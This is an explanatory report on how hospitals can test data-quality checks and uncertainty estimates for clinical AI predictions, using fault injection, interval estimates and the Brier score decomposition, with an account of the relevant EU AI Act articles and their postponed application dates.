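The study does not justify hiding measurement uncertainty in a hospital. The researchers kept the model accurate, so they could not test whether hiding it also makes people trust wrong predictions. Participants also could not ask for a new measurement, and allowing a doctor to do so is the main reason to report that a reading is uncertain. An instruction such as "repeat the creatinine test, because the result could change the treatment" may be more useful than a range on every feature, but the study did not test this.

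### Testing before release

A hospital can test its checks by taking past records with known outcomes, adding realistic faults and running the records through the whole system. Kläs notes that serious quality problems may be rare in a representative sample and recommends adding artificial examples of them. Each fault should enter where it would in practice, so a unit error belongs in the transferred file, before the software converts units.

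The hospital should fix all thresholds on ordinary records first, and then test one fault at a time:

- multiply a creatinine value by 88.4
- exchange one result, or all results, between two patients
- replace a current value with an old one
- add the extra noise of an ageing analyser
- delete values in the patterns that occur on the wards
- leave a group of patients out of training and test on that group

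It should also measure how much each fault harms predictions with the checks off. Otherwise it may repeat the problem of the fund test, where the faults did too little damage to show whether the checks were useful.

For each fault, the report should give separate results for the input checks and predictive uncertainty, including how many faulty records and how many correct records each one flagged. It should also give the number of wrong predictions that neither flagged. This number matters most, because these errors would reach a doctor without a warning. If the records contain a more accurate measurement for comparison, repeating the analysis for different groups of patients could show whether the device works less well for some of them.

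The number of test records also affects how precisely a check's detection rate can be estimated. If a check finds 19 of 20 swapped results, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 75% to almost 100%. If it finds 95 of 100, the interval runs from 89% to 98%. Since no one can list every fault in advance, at least one type should be kept out of the tuning and used only for testing, as when the surgical monitor was tested on an unfamiliar kind of damage.

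If the system states a probability of error for each case, the hospital can score it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) splits this into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

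The variance depends only on the model's overall error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate risky cases from safe ones, and unreliability measures how far they are from the observed error rates. Suppose a model is wrong for 2% of patients in one half of the population and 18% in the other. A system that assigns every patient a 10% chance of error scores 0.090, and one that assigns each half its actual error rate scores 0.084. The second system is far more useful, but the total scores are almost the same, so the hospital should report the three parts as well.

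### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems that are relevant to both input and predictive uncertainty, but Articles 10, 14 and 15 do not require any particular measure of either.

Article 10 requires the data that developers use for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine these data for biases and gaps, and take into account the setting in which people will use the system. The article does not cover a faulty blood test that arrives after release. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

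Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. A display that raises trust without making the predictions more accurate, as suppression might, could work against that oversight.

Under Article 15, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Developers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use and make it as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to provide this resilience, and such a plan could include a rule that withholds a prediction when an input fails a check.

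*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) suggests that uncertainty estimation can help meet Article 15 by detecting faults and out-of-distribution inputs, but acknowledges that nothing guarantees the quality of the estimates when the data shift. A developer who relied on predictive uncertainty alone could miss a creatinine value recorded in the wrong unit, which is the kind of fault Article 15 is about.

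These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.
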